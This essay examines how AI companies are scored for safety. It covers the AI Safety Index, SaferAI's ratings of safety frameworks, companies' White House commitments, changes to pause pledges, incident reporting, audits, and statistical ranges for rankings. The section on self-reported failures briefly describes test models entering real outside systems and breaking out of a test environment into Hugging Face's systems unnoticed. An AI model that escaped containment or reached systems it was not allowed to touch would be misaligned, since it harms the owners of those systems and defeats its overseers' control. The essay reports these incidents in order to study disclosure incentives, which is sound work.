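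The Current Harms domain depends less on what companies write, because outsiders can run safety tests on a model without its developer's help. Alibaba and Z.ai both got their best grade there, a C−. A disclosure index like Stanford's would miss these results. But the tests cover only part of the subject. One reviewer described the domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute lists suicides and the concentration of power among the harms that tests don't capture well.

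### The case for judgement and secrecy

Letting reviewers set their own weights has advantages. OpenAI would get full marks on a yes-or-no question about whether outsiders test its models. But the company told the institute that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so the testing did little to protect against risks from that use. Reviewers can give partial credit for late testing. They can also notice when a company's lobbying contradicts its chief executive's speeches, as they did with Google DeepMind.

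Fixed grading standards are also useful because a ranking always puts one company first, even if every company is dangerous, while a panel using an absolute scale can give that company a C+. Readers don't always notice the difference. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, wrote that independent experts considered Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, and contrasted this with reports linking its technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

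That contrast is partly a result of averaging. Military use is one of nine indicators in Current Harms. With equal weights, dropping from an A to an F on it would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07 points, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Reviewers could have given military use far more weight. A reader who thinks it should outweigh everything else can't use the total to compare companies on that basis.

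The military indicator also shows how discretion can lead to uneven treatment. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use, and xAI has promised the armed forces AI "without ideological constraints". Yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic. They may have marked the others down without saying so, since written comments are optional. If they didn't, they penalised only Anthropic for something its competitors also did. A rule requiring reviewers to comment on every company's military work would make clear which happened.

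Keeping individual grades confidential can be justified. The reviewers are volunteers, and the academics among them may need companies' cooperation for their research. A professor who knows a company will see her F may be tempted to give a D instead. V-Dem deals with this by publishing its experts' ratings without their names, but the institute has already named its seven reviewers. If only two or three of them grade a domain, replacing their names with codes wouldn't do much to hide who gave which grade.

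The institute could publish more without exposing individual reviewers. It could go back to publishing the domain scores, along with the number of graders. It could also report the standard error of the gap between each company and the next one in the table, calculated from all the reviewers' grades. This would almost certainly show that Z.ai and Alibaba are tied.

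## Published safety frameworks, promises and conduct

Safety frameworks are one of the AI Safety Index's six domains, and the research organisation SaferAI rates them separately in much more detail. A safety framework is a company's published plan for which dangers trigger which precautions. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection against theft and misuse once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

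Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, following an idea from METR, a group that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

### How SaferAI marks a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done for SaferAI, scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from established high-risk industries to AI. The criteria are divided into four parts, each worth a quarter of the score.

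| Part | What a framework should contain | Median mark | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risk | Which dangers the company tracks, how it looks for new ones, how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing risk | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable signs that a model has become dangerous | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Treating risk | Precautions against theft, misuse and loss of control | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
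| Governing risk | Who decides, who checks the decisions, what the company publishes | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |

Each criterion gets one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, and one that covers it moderately well, with important gaps, gets 50. SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important, and firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic's score is the average of its marks for the four parts:

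(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34

The right-hand column below shows what the scores would be without the part on governance.

| Company | Score | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 16% |
| Amazon | 18% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 11% |
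| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 8% |

Anthropic leads only because of its governance score. Its one-point lead is also within the range of ordinary disagreement between scorers. Raising a criterion of average weight from 50 to 75 adds 25/65, or about 0.4 points, so three such increases for OpenAI would close the gap.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would drop from third place to fifth if governance were left out of the score. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. A document written with help from the people who set the criteria will probably cover more of them, even if the marking is fair. Readers can check the marking, because SaferAI published a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 marks.

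The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately ambitious. Stelling and colleagues combined the best mark that any company got on each criterion, which gave a hypothetical framework scoring 51 per cent. A company with the median score of 18 per cent could therefore nearly triple it by adopting its competitors' best practice on each criterion. On some criteria, even the best marks were low. For example, no company got more than 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed.

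These percentages aren't comparable with SaferAI's first ratings. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes those ratings as grades out of 5, and they also counted research papers and other public documents. Stelling and colleagues dropped those documents because large companies publish more of them and a paper may describe an experiment the company never repeated.

SaferAI also leaves companies that have no framework out of its table. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one and then didn't. They would presumably have scored 0, below Cohere, which published a weak framework and comes last in the table.

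### What a high mark leaves unknown

A high score shows that a document covers much of what a risk manager would look for, in language firm enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks its commitments. Such a document is useful, but the score doesn't show whether the plan is good. A company can get credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it.

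A mark for publishing a safety framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. An early draft of the framework also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

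Conversely, a company with careful habits but a thin safety framework will score too low. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rank the safety frameworks of Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. SaferAI scores Meta one point higher because its framework describes in more detail how a disaster could unfold, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C−. Neither gap is large enough to show which company has the better framework.

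### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, guarding them against theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and uses evidence up to the end of 2024.

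The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80 per cent) and Google (77 per cent). Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published about their conduct, not on the conduct itself. They accepted only documents that the companies had released themselves, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside tests. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. On each of the other seven, a company could do everything it had promised, publish nothing about it and score 0.

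This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights from theft, on which eleven of the sixteen companies scored 0. Some of them may have poor security, and others may not want to describe their defences to thieves. The study's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent, while its results section gives 22.9. The lower figure must be right, because 22.9 per cent of the 48 available points is eleven, and the five companies that scored above 0 got at most two points each.

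Companies could also score points for doing little. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of the sixteen don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations. Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

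The commitments were vague enough to make scoring difficult. Two researchers marked every company separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the answers. Since slightly more than half the final answers were yes, they would have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method the study borrowed. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic is well within the margin of disagreement between the two researchers.

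The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the rest. Large companies with safety teams may really have kept more of their promises, but they also have more people to write about it, and the study can't separate the two effects.

### How companies changed their pledges to pause

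The most consequential promise in a safety framework is to stop if the precautions aren't ready. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed its stronger security standard, "we will pause training until" that standard was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced most such pledges with recommendations for the whole industry, saying "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if its precautions are weaker than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, it makes no promise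 to delay.

Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone will fall behind, leaving the least careful companies to set the pace. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but any company can do that without a policy. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the February wording on unilateral commitments.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, points out that a footnote to the old pledge let Anthropic lower its precautions if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many readers had taken the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct them.

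OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public announcement and an assessment that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI kept the rule that a model at its highest danger level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

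The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. It adds that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all supported an option to pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped together on terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first.

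A few weeks later, OpenAI did stop some of its work on its own. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at that level, and that it had never before paused any development over safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI also put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold.

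This is the best evidence so far that a framework can affect what a company does, even after the company has loosened it. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month, including a security incident of its own. OpenAI also decided for itself that the threshold applied. It is now rewriting the framework, and nobody knows whether the next version will require a pause in the same circumstances.

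Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models didn't need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been correct, since a company with adequate safeguards has no reason to stop. But SaferAI had scored the two companies only a point apart, so readers couldn't have foreseen from the scores that one would drop its pledge and the other would act on it. Each score was based on a document that the company was free to replace, as was Twitter's top score before its sale.

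Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with Anthropic's change but came to see it more positively. They argue that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic promises to publish every three to six months and which must explain why it is going ahead with its models. Their argument is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty but a less convincing defence of the policy, because, as they acknowledge, the old pledge would have made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate precautions. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the reports.

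A rating that rewards firm language would lower Anthropic's score for admitting that it might not pause, but not the score of a competitor with the same intentions and a more firmly worded document.

### When a company reports its own failure

According to Williams and Freund, another drawback of the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. An index that takes points off for every admitted failure likewise gives companies a reason not to admit failures.

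In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the US congressman Ted Lieu, describes disclosures involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta blamed its case on an outside testing company's misconfiguration. Google later confirmed similar incidents, according to the Indian Express (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases and judged that its models had behaved recklessly.

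All four companies were among the six highest scorers in the White House study. They also build some of the most capable models and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities to discover this kind of failure, while a company that never runs demanding tests will have none on record.

A clean record can also mean that the company missed something. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI didn't notice at the time. If nobody had discovered the breach, OpenAI would have disclosed nothing, even though it wasn't hiding anything.

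The following invented companies show how badly a simple count can mislead.

| | Company R | Company S |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 4 | 8 |
| Incidents the company noticed | 3 | 2 |
| Incidents it reported | 3 | 1 |

An index that counts reported incidents would rank developer S above developer R, even though S had twice as many incidents, failed to detect most of them and concealed one.

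Counts of attacks on journalists have the same weakness, since a country with a frightened press may record no attacks. Under RSF's pre-2022 rule, a low count couldn't raise a country's score. If the same rule were applied to companies, reporting an incident would still lower a company's score, so it would still be safer not to report.

V-Dem handles this better by giving its lowest mark on harassment to countries with a silenced press. A similar index for AI companies would give its worst mark to a developer that can't detect incidents or doesn't routinely report them. A developer that monitors well and publishes what went wrong would score higher, even though its failure is on record.

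An index also has to make honesty pay. Suppose a failure costs F points, reporting it earns back R, and a company caught hiding it loses a further C. If outsiders discover hidden failures with probability p, a company that cares only about its score will do better by reporting when:

F − R < p(F + C)

The table shows how large the extra penalty for hiding must be when a failure costs 10 points.

| Chance of discovery | Points back for reporting | Extra penalty needed |
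|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | More than 40 |
| 20% | 5 | More than 15 |
| 50% | 0 | More than 10 |
| 50% | 5 | Any |

Few indices could deduct 40 points for one concealed incident, so it is more practical to give credit for reporting incidents and to make concealed ones more likely to be discovered. The credit should be smaller than the penalty for the incident itself, or a company could raise its score by having accidents and describing them well.

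Credit for disclosing a failure should also depend on how serious the failure was, because minor failures are easy to admit. In 2024 Anthropic reported several breaches of its own policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and said that all of them posed minimal risk. Publishing the list was good practice, but it is weak evidence that the company would be as open about a serious breach. Anthropic also dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

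### What new rules add

Laws and audits can make discovery more likely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes reporting rules that took effect in California in January 2026 and start in New York in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. At the federal level, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported a voluntary agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to hire outside auditors.

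| Rule | Starts | What it adds | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: published frameworks | 2026 and 2027 | A public safety plan | Mostly more documents |
| SB 53: incident reports | 2026 | A report within 15 days | Some evidence of practice |
| RAISE Act: incident reports | 2027 | A report within 72 hours | Some evidence of practice |
| Illinois' SB 315: audits | 2028 | A yearly independent audit | Could make practice checkable |
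| White House agreement: auditors | By 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor at six companies | Depends on what the auditors examine |

The duty to publish a framework has led some companies to produce additional documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its safety work. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A rater now has to decide which of a company's documents to score. Stelling and colleagues chose Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

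According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones. For example, a company that changes "will" pause to "may consider" pausing can hardly break its promise. A rating that rewards firm language, as SaferAI's does, helps offset this incentive to be vague.

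Incident reports are more informative than promises because they describe things that happened. Where the law requires a report, a company that files none is in effect claiming that it knows of no reportable incident, and a false claim is illegal. But companies can't report incidents they failed to notice, and how much they must report depends on which incidents count as critical. If the reports stay with the authorities, an index-maker will learn little from them.

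Audits could fill some of these gaps, since an auditor with access to internal records can look for incidents that the company missed or kept quiet about. But audits vary widely in depth. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, and excludes substantive outcomes from that review. Such a review could confirm that a risk report came out on time without checking whether its conclusions were right.

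Anthropic also promises a fuller outside review of a risk report, including its reasoning, but only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The company's leaders and trustees decide whether those conditions apply. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one.

The White House agreement leaves the depth of the audits open for now. The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. The auditors will be most useful to outsiders if they test whether the companies followed their frameworks, and if they publish what they find.

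The agreement would cover five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, counting xAI through SpaceX, but not Mistral or the three Chinese developers. If auditors publish unflattering findings about the five, an index that simply takes points off for bad news could favour the four that nobody has audited.

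## Building a score for AI developers from these cases

An index that treats audited and unaudited companies fairly has to separate what a company writes about itself from what outsiders have checked. It should also show how sure its raters are. None of the four company indices does both, but the seven cases together contain most of the necessary parts.

| Index | Who judges | How many | Weights | Policy or practice | Uncertainty published | When the method changes |
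|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSF | Anonymous journalists, academics and lawyers; staff count attacks | About ten per country | Fixed | Mostly practice | No | Changed all at once in 2022, with a warning but no rescoring |
| Freedom House | Analysts, advisers and staff | 134 analysts and 28 advisers in all | Fixed | Both, with more emphasis on practice | No | Changes gradually |
| V-Dem | Anonymous experts | About five per country and topic | Fixed for topics, estimated for experts | Mostly practice | Yes | New experts also rate selected past years |
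| Ranking Digital Rights | Its own researchers | Two teams | Fixed | Published policy | No | Rescores some older answers |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Its own researchers | Two per company | Fixed | Disclosure about both | Only how often scorers agree | New questions in 2025, no rescoring |
| AI Safety Index | Named experts | Seven, but not all in every domain | Free within six equal domains | Both | No | Small changes, no rescoring |
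| SaferAI's framework ratings | Its own researchers | Six authors | Fixed | Stated policy | No | New scale, old ratings not comparable |

The three company indices with fixed weights all score documents, since a researcher can settle a question about a document by reading it. The AI Safety Index also tries to grade conduct, but without fixed weights. Nobody yet scores AI developers' conduct with a fixed formula.

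### Where the comparison with countries breaks down

RSF ranks 180 countries and territories, so adding one in the middle of the table would hardly matter, but the AI Safety Index ranks only nine companies. If a tenth had joined the July 2026 edition with a score of 1.00, five of the nine would have dropped a place. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies partly from a public leaderboard of the most capable models. When it checked in April, DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Without DeepSeek, Mistral would have ranked eighth instead of ninth. A single grade can also change the order. If one reviewer had graded Alibaba a step higher, it would probably have ranked ahead of Z.ai.

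Having so few companies also rules out some statistical methods. One such method derives weights from how the indicators vary together, which avoids an argument about values. The OECD's handbook warns against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators for nine companies, so its weights have to come from somebody's judgement.

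Governments control some of the evidence about themselves, but exiles, foreign correspondents and aid workers supply much of the rest. Most of the evidence about an AI company's internal safety work comes from the company. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute doesn't grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

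The OECD's handbook calls such gaps "not missing at random", meaning that the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. High-income households, for example, may be less likely to report their income. A company with weak security likewise has a reason not to describe it. No statistical test can detect this pattern, and filling the gap with the average of the companies that answered could give the company far too high a score.

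Scoring undisclosed information as zero is also a guess, and a harsh one if the company has a good reason for secrecy. Publishing a range is more honest. If a company averages 60 on indicators that make up 80 per cent of the score and discloses nothing about the rest, its score is between 48 (if the rest deserves 0) and 68 (if it deserves 100). The company can narrow the range by publishing more, and ranking companies by the lower figure gives them a reason to do so.

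AI companies also change faster than most press laws. The July 2026 edition assessed DeepSeek's V3.2, although DeepSeek had already released V4. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, the same month the institute stopped collecting evidence. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work. A score should therefore list the date of its evidence and the models it covers. The index-maker should also mark the score as out of date when a company replaces the policy or model it assessed.

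### One design with two marks

Suppose an index gives each developer two scores out of 100, one for stated policy and one for practice. Lab X has excellent written policies but often ignores them, Lab Y is middling on both, and Lab Z has sparse written policies but is careful in practice.

| | Lab X | Lab Y | Lab Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Practice | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| **Weighted average** | | | |
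| Policy 70%, practice 30% | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| Equal weights | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Policy 30%, practice 70% | 55 | 60 | 66 |
| **Geometric mean** | | | |
| Policy 70%, practice 30% | 70.6 | 60 | 52.5 |
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 | 58.1 |
| Policy 30%, practice 70% | 51.0 | 60 | 64.3 |

The ranking reverses because the labs come in opposite orders on the two marks. No lab beats another on both, so the evidence alone doesn't rank any pair of them, and the weights decide everything. If w is the weight on policy, the weighted averages are:

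X = 40 + 50w

Y = 60

Z = 75 − 30w

X overtakes Y when w passes 0.40 and overtakes Z at about 0.44. Y overtakes Z at 0.50. All three changes happen in a narrow range where a reasonable person might well set the weight. Y can't come first whatever the weights, even though it is the only lab without a mark below 50.

Equal weights sound neutral, but they give X a five-point lead, because its 30 extra points for policy outweigh the 20 points it lacks on practice. The geometric mean with equal weights is the square root of the two marks multiplied together, so it compares ratios instead of differences. X's policy mark is one and a half times Y's, and its practice mark is two-thirds of Y's. These ratios cancel out, and both labs score 60:

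√(90 × 40) = √(60 × 60) = 60

The choice of mean also affects what a company gains by improving. Under an equally weighted average, X gains five points by adding ten to either mark, and writing a better document is usually easier than changing what staff do. Under the geometric mean, ten more points for practice would raise X from 60 to 67.1, while ten more for policy would raise it only to 63.2. The OECD's handbook likewise argues that countries have more reason to work on their weak areas when the index is geometric.

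The index-maker still has to choose weights. X and Z also swap places under the geometric mean as the weights change, and Y comes first only if policy counts for between about 44 and 50 per cent. Zeros are another problem, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. DeepSeek scored 0 for Existential Safety in December 2025, so a geometric mean of its six domains would have cut its total from 1.02 to 0. V-Dem reduces this effect in its electoral index by basing only half the score on the product.

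If good documents should never make up for bad practice, the OECD's handbook says neither mean is suitable. It recommends methods that use only the labs' rank on each criterion and look for a compromise between the rankings. With two equally important criteria, X, Y and Z tie, because each lab beats each of the others on exactly one criterion. The index-maker would find it hard to improve on that result without defending a particular weight, and can publish both marks instead.

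### How to test whether a ranking is stable

The OECD's handbook recommends recalculating an index under other choices its makers could reasonably have made, such as leaving out an indicator, treating missing data differently or using another kind of average. This gives a range of ranks for each country or company.

Weights are the easiest choice to test. Suppose the index-maker would accept any policy weight from 30 to 70 per cent and treats all as equally likely. Under a weighted average, X comes first in 66 per cent of cases and Z in 34 per cent, but X also comes last in 25 per cent. These figures depend on the range of weights, so they aren't the odds that X is the best lab. If the range is 40 to 60 per cent, X comes first in 81 per cent of cases.

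The next test is to recalculate the ranking with one reviewer left out at a time. Suppose five reviewers score X an average of five points above Y, with individual gaps of −2, −1, 0, 2 and 26 points. Without the last reviewer, Y leads by a quarter of a point. That reviewer may be a specialist who noticed something the others missed, but the index-maker should check before publishing the ranking.

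In resampling, a computer repeatedly draws a new panel of five from the same five reviewers, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. In this example, X leads in 77 per cent of the new panels and Y in 20 per cent, and they tie in the rest.

Resampling has a serious weakness when it comes to ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) show in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* that the ranges it produces can miss the true rank too often, particularly when scores are close together. Their alternative is the method that put the United Kingdom between 7th and 23rd in mathematics. For each pair of scores, it calculates:

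gap ± c × standard error of the gap

The multiplier c is larger than the usual 1.96 because all the margins for one company have to hold at once with 95 per cent confidence. With four comparisons, c can be as high as about 2.5. A competitor is clearly ahead or clearly behind if the whole margin lies on one side of zero. Then:

best possible rank = 1 + number clearly ahead

worst possible rank = total number − number clearly behind

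Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by upward mobility between generations.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4–5 |

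Linton is clearly ahead of Trenton, and Albany is clearly behind it. Either of the other two could be ahead of or behind Trenton, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth. Jordan could even rank last, because its estimate is so imprecise.

Chetverikov and colleagues have published free software for these calculations, but an index-maker has to supply the standard errors. The Future of Life Institute publishes none, so the next table assumes a standard error of 0.3 for every gap in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. With eight comparisons per company, c is at most about 2.73, which gives a margin of 0.82.

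| Company | Score | Published rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 1–3 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 1–4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 3–7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 4–9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 6 | 4–9 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 4–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 9 | 5–9 |

Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over Meta would be clear if this were the only comparison being made, because the margin would be 0.59. The ranges would be narrower if the reviewers agreed more closely than the table assumes. The true ranges could also be wider, because the method relies on averages behaving as they do in large samples, and there are only seven reviewers.

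*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) takes this further by including a disputed value judgement in the test. It counts one society as ahead of another only if the margin stays above zero for every value of a parameter in its welfare formula. An AI index could do the same with weights. If policy can count for anything from 30 to 70 per cent of the score, X, Y and Z each get a range of ranks from first to third, even if the reviewers make no errors.

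### More than a hundred countries that nobody could tell apart

*The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, 2009) measured the uncertainty in three well-known indices: Freedom in the World, the United Nations' Human Development Index and the World Bank's Doing Business, which ranked countries by how business-friendly their regulations were. It treated each index's indicators as noisy signals of one underlying quality. A ranking would be exact if all the indicators put the countries in the same order, and it became less certain the more they disagreed.

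In Doing Business, more than 100 of the 181 countries were almost impossible to tell apart. The World Bank praised Georgia for reaching 18th place, but its 95 per cent range ran from 14th to 60th. Mauritius ranked 27th, with a range of 21st to 86th. Macedonia, which bought a full-page advertisement to announce its improved position, had a range of 67th to 119th. Freedom in the World separated countries better, except at the top, where seven countries had full marks on everything.

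Assuming a single underlying quality would cause problems in an AI index. Lab X's marks of 90 and 40 would look like noisy measurements of the same thing, when both could be accurate. The method would work better if applied separately to policy indicators and practice indicators. The University of Oslo's *Dubious rankings with great political significance* reports that the World Bank responded to the research by presenting its rankings with slightly less certainty.

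Doing Business ended for a different reason. The World Bank (2021) discontinued it that September after an investigation into irregular data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. According to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders under pressure from national governments pressed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that the investigators also found pressure from the office of the bank's president to raise China's score by changing the method. Kristalina Georgieva, a senior World Bank official in 2018, rejected the findings about her own role. Changing the method is a discreet way to help a favoured country, because any single change can look like an improvement. An AI index faces the same danger if it depends on the companies for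 money or access, or if its raters hope to work for them. Settling the method before the evidence comes in, and publishing the marks behind each score, would make such favours much easier to spot.

### What each remedy costs

An index-maker that has already marked both policy and practice can publish separate scores with little extra work. Doing so also removes the weighting that decided the order of X, Y and Z. The main drawback is less publicity, because there may be no overall winner to announce. Some journalists will average the two scores anyway. The practice score will usually be less certain, since outsiders see so little of what companies do. It is still worth publishing with a wide range, because otherwise a company could get credit for good conduct just by writing a good policy.

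Tiers would stop readers from treating Z.ai's lead of 0.01 as meaningful, but someone has to decide where each tier ends. Under the assumptions in the table above, the method can't distinguish Meta from either Google DeepMind or Z.ai, yet Google DeepMind is clearly ahead of Z.ai. Any border between Google DeepMind and Z.ai would therefore separate Meta from one of them without evidence of a difference. Printing each company's range of ranks avoids this problem, though a range is harder to explain in a headline.

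If an index released its individual grades, outsiders could run all the tests of reviewers, but they might also work out who gave which grade, especially where only a few people grade a domain. Giving each reviewer a different code in each domain would make this harder, but outsiders could then no longer test the effect of removing one reviewer from the whole index. A reasonable compromise is for the index-maker to run the tests, publish the results and let an independent statistician check them.

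Rescoring past years takes fairly little work for an index of documents, as Ranking Digital Rights has shown. It is harder for a panel that judges conduct, because reviewers know what happened next. Anyone regrading Twitter's 2022 policies today would find it hard to set aside what they know about the sale. An index-maker can avoid hindsight by scoring the new evidence under both the old and new methods. When the Future of Life Institute added its two indicators to Current Harms, each reviewer in that domain could have also graded without them, which would have added only nine grades per reviewer.

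A public log of changes would also help. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies revise their safety frameworks without one, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment. Readers of an index have the same difficulty when its questions change.

Outside verification is the most valuable remedy and the most expensive. No index-maker can check every claim, but checking a random sample can still reveal false ones. If three of a company's 30 claims are false, an auditor who checks five at random has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking ten raises the chance to 72 per cent. Unless the law requires access, the auditor needs the company's permission, and often its money too. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to their outside evaluators. An index could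 print the answers beside each test result and mark every claim as checked or unchecked.

One successful audit may reveal little about the rest of a company. VoxEU's *The demise of Doing Business* cites research showing that the way rules work in practice varies more between firms within a country than between countries. An AI company could similarly test one model carefully and rush the next, so auditors should look at several releases.

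If one panel grades every company, shared test cases like V-Dem's descriptions of invented countries would do little to improve the ranking. They would be more useful for measuring change over time. Suppose a panel gives an invented company 2.0 one year and 1.7 the next, while a real company falls from 2.3 to 2.1. The panel has probably become stricter, and the real company may even have improved, because its score fell by less. Reviewers might remember their old answers, so the index-maker would need new cases of similar difficulty. It would need several, because a few people's grades for one case are uncertain too. The AI Safety Index's volunteers already read a great deal of evidence, and they may not agree to grade invented companies as well.
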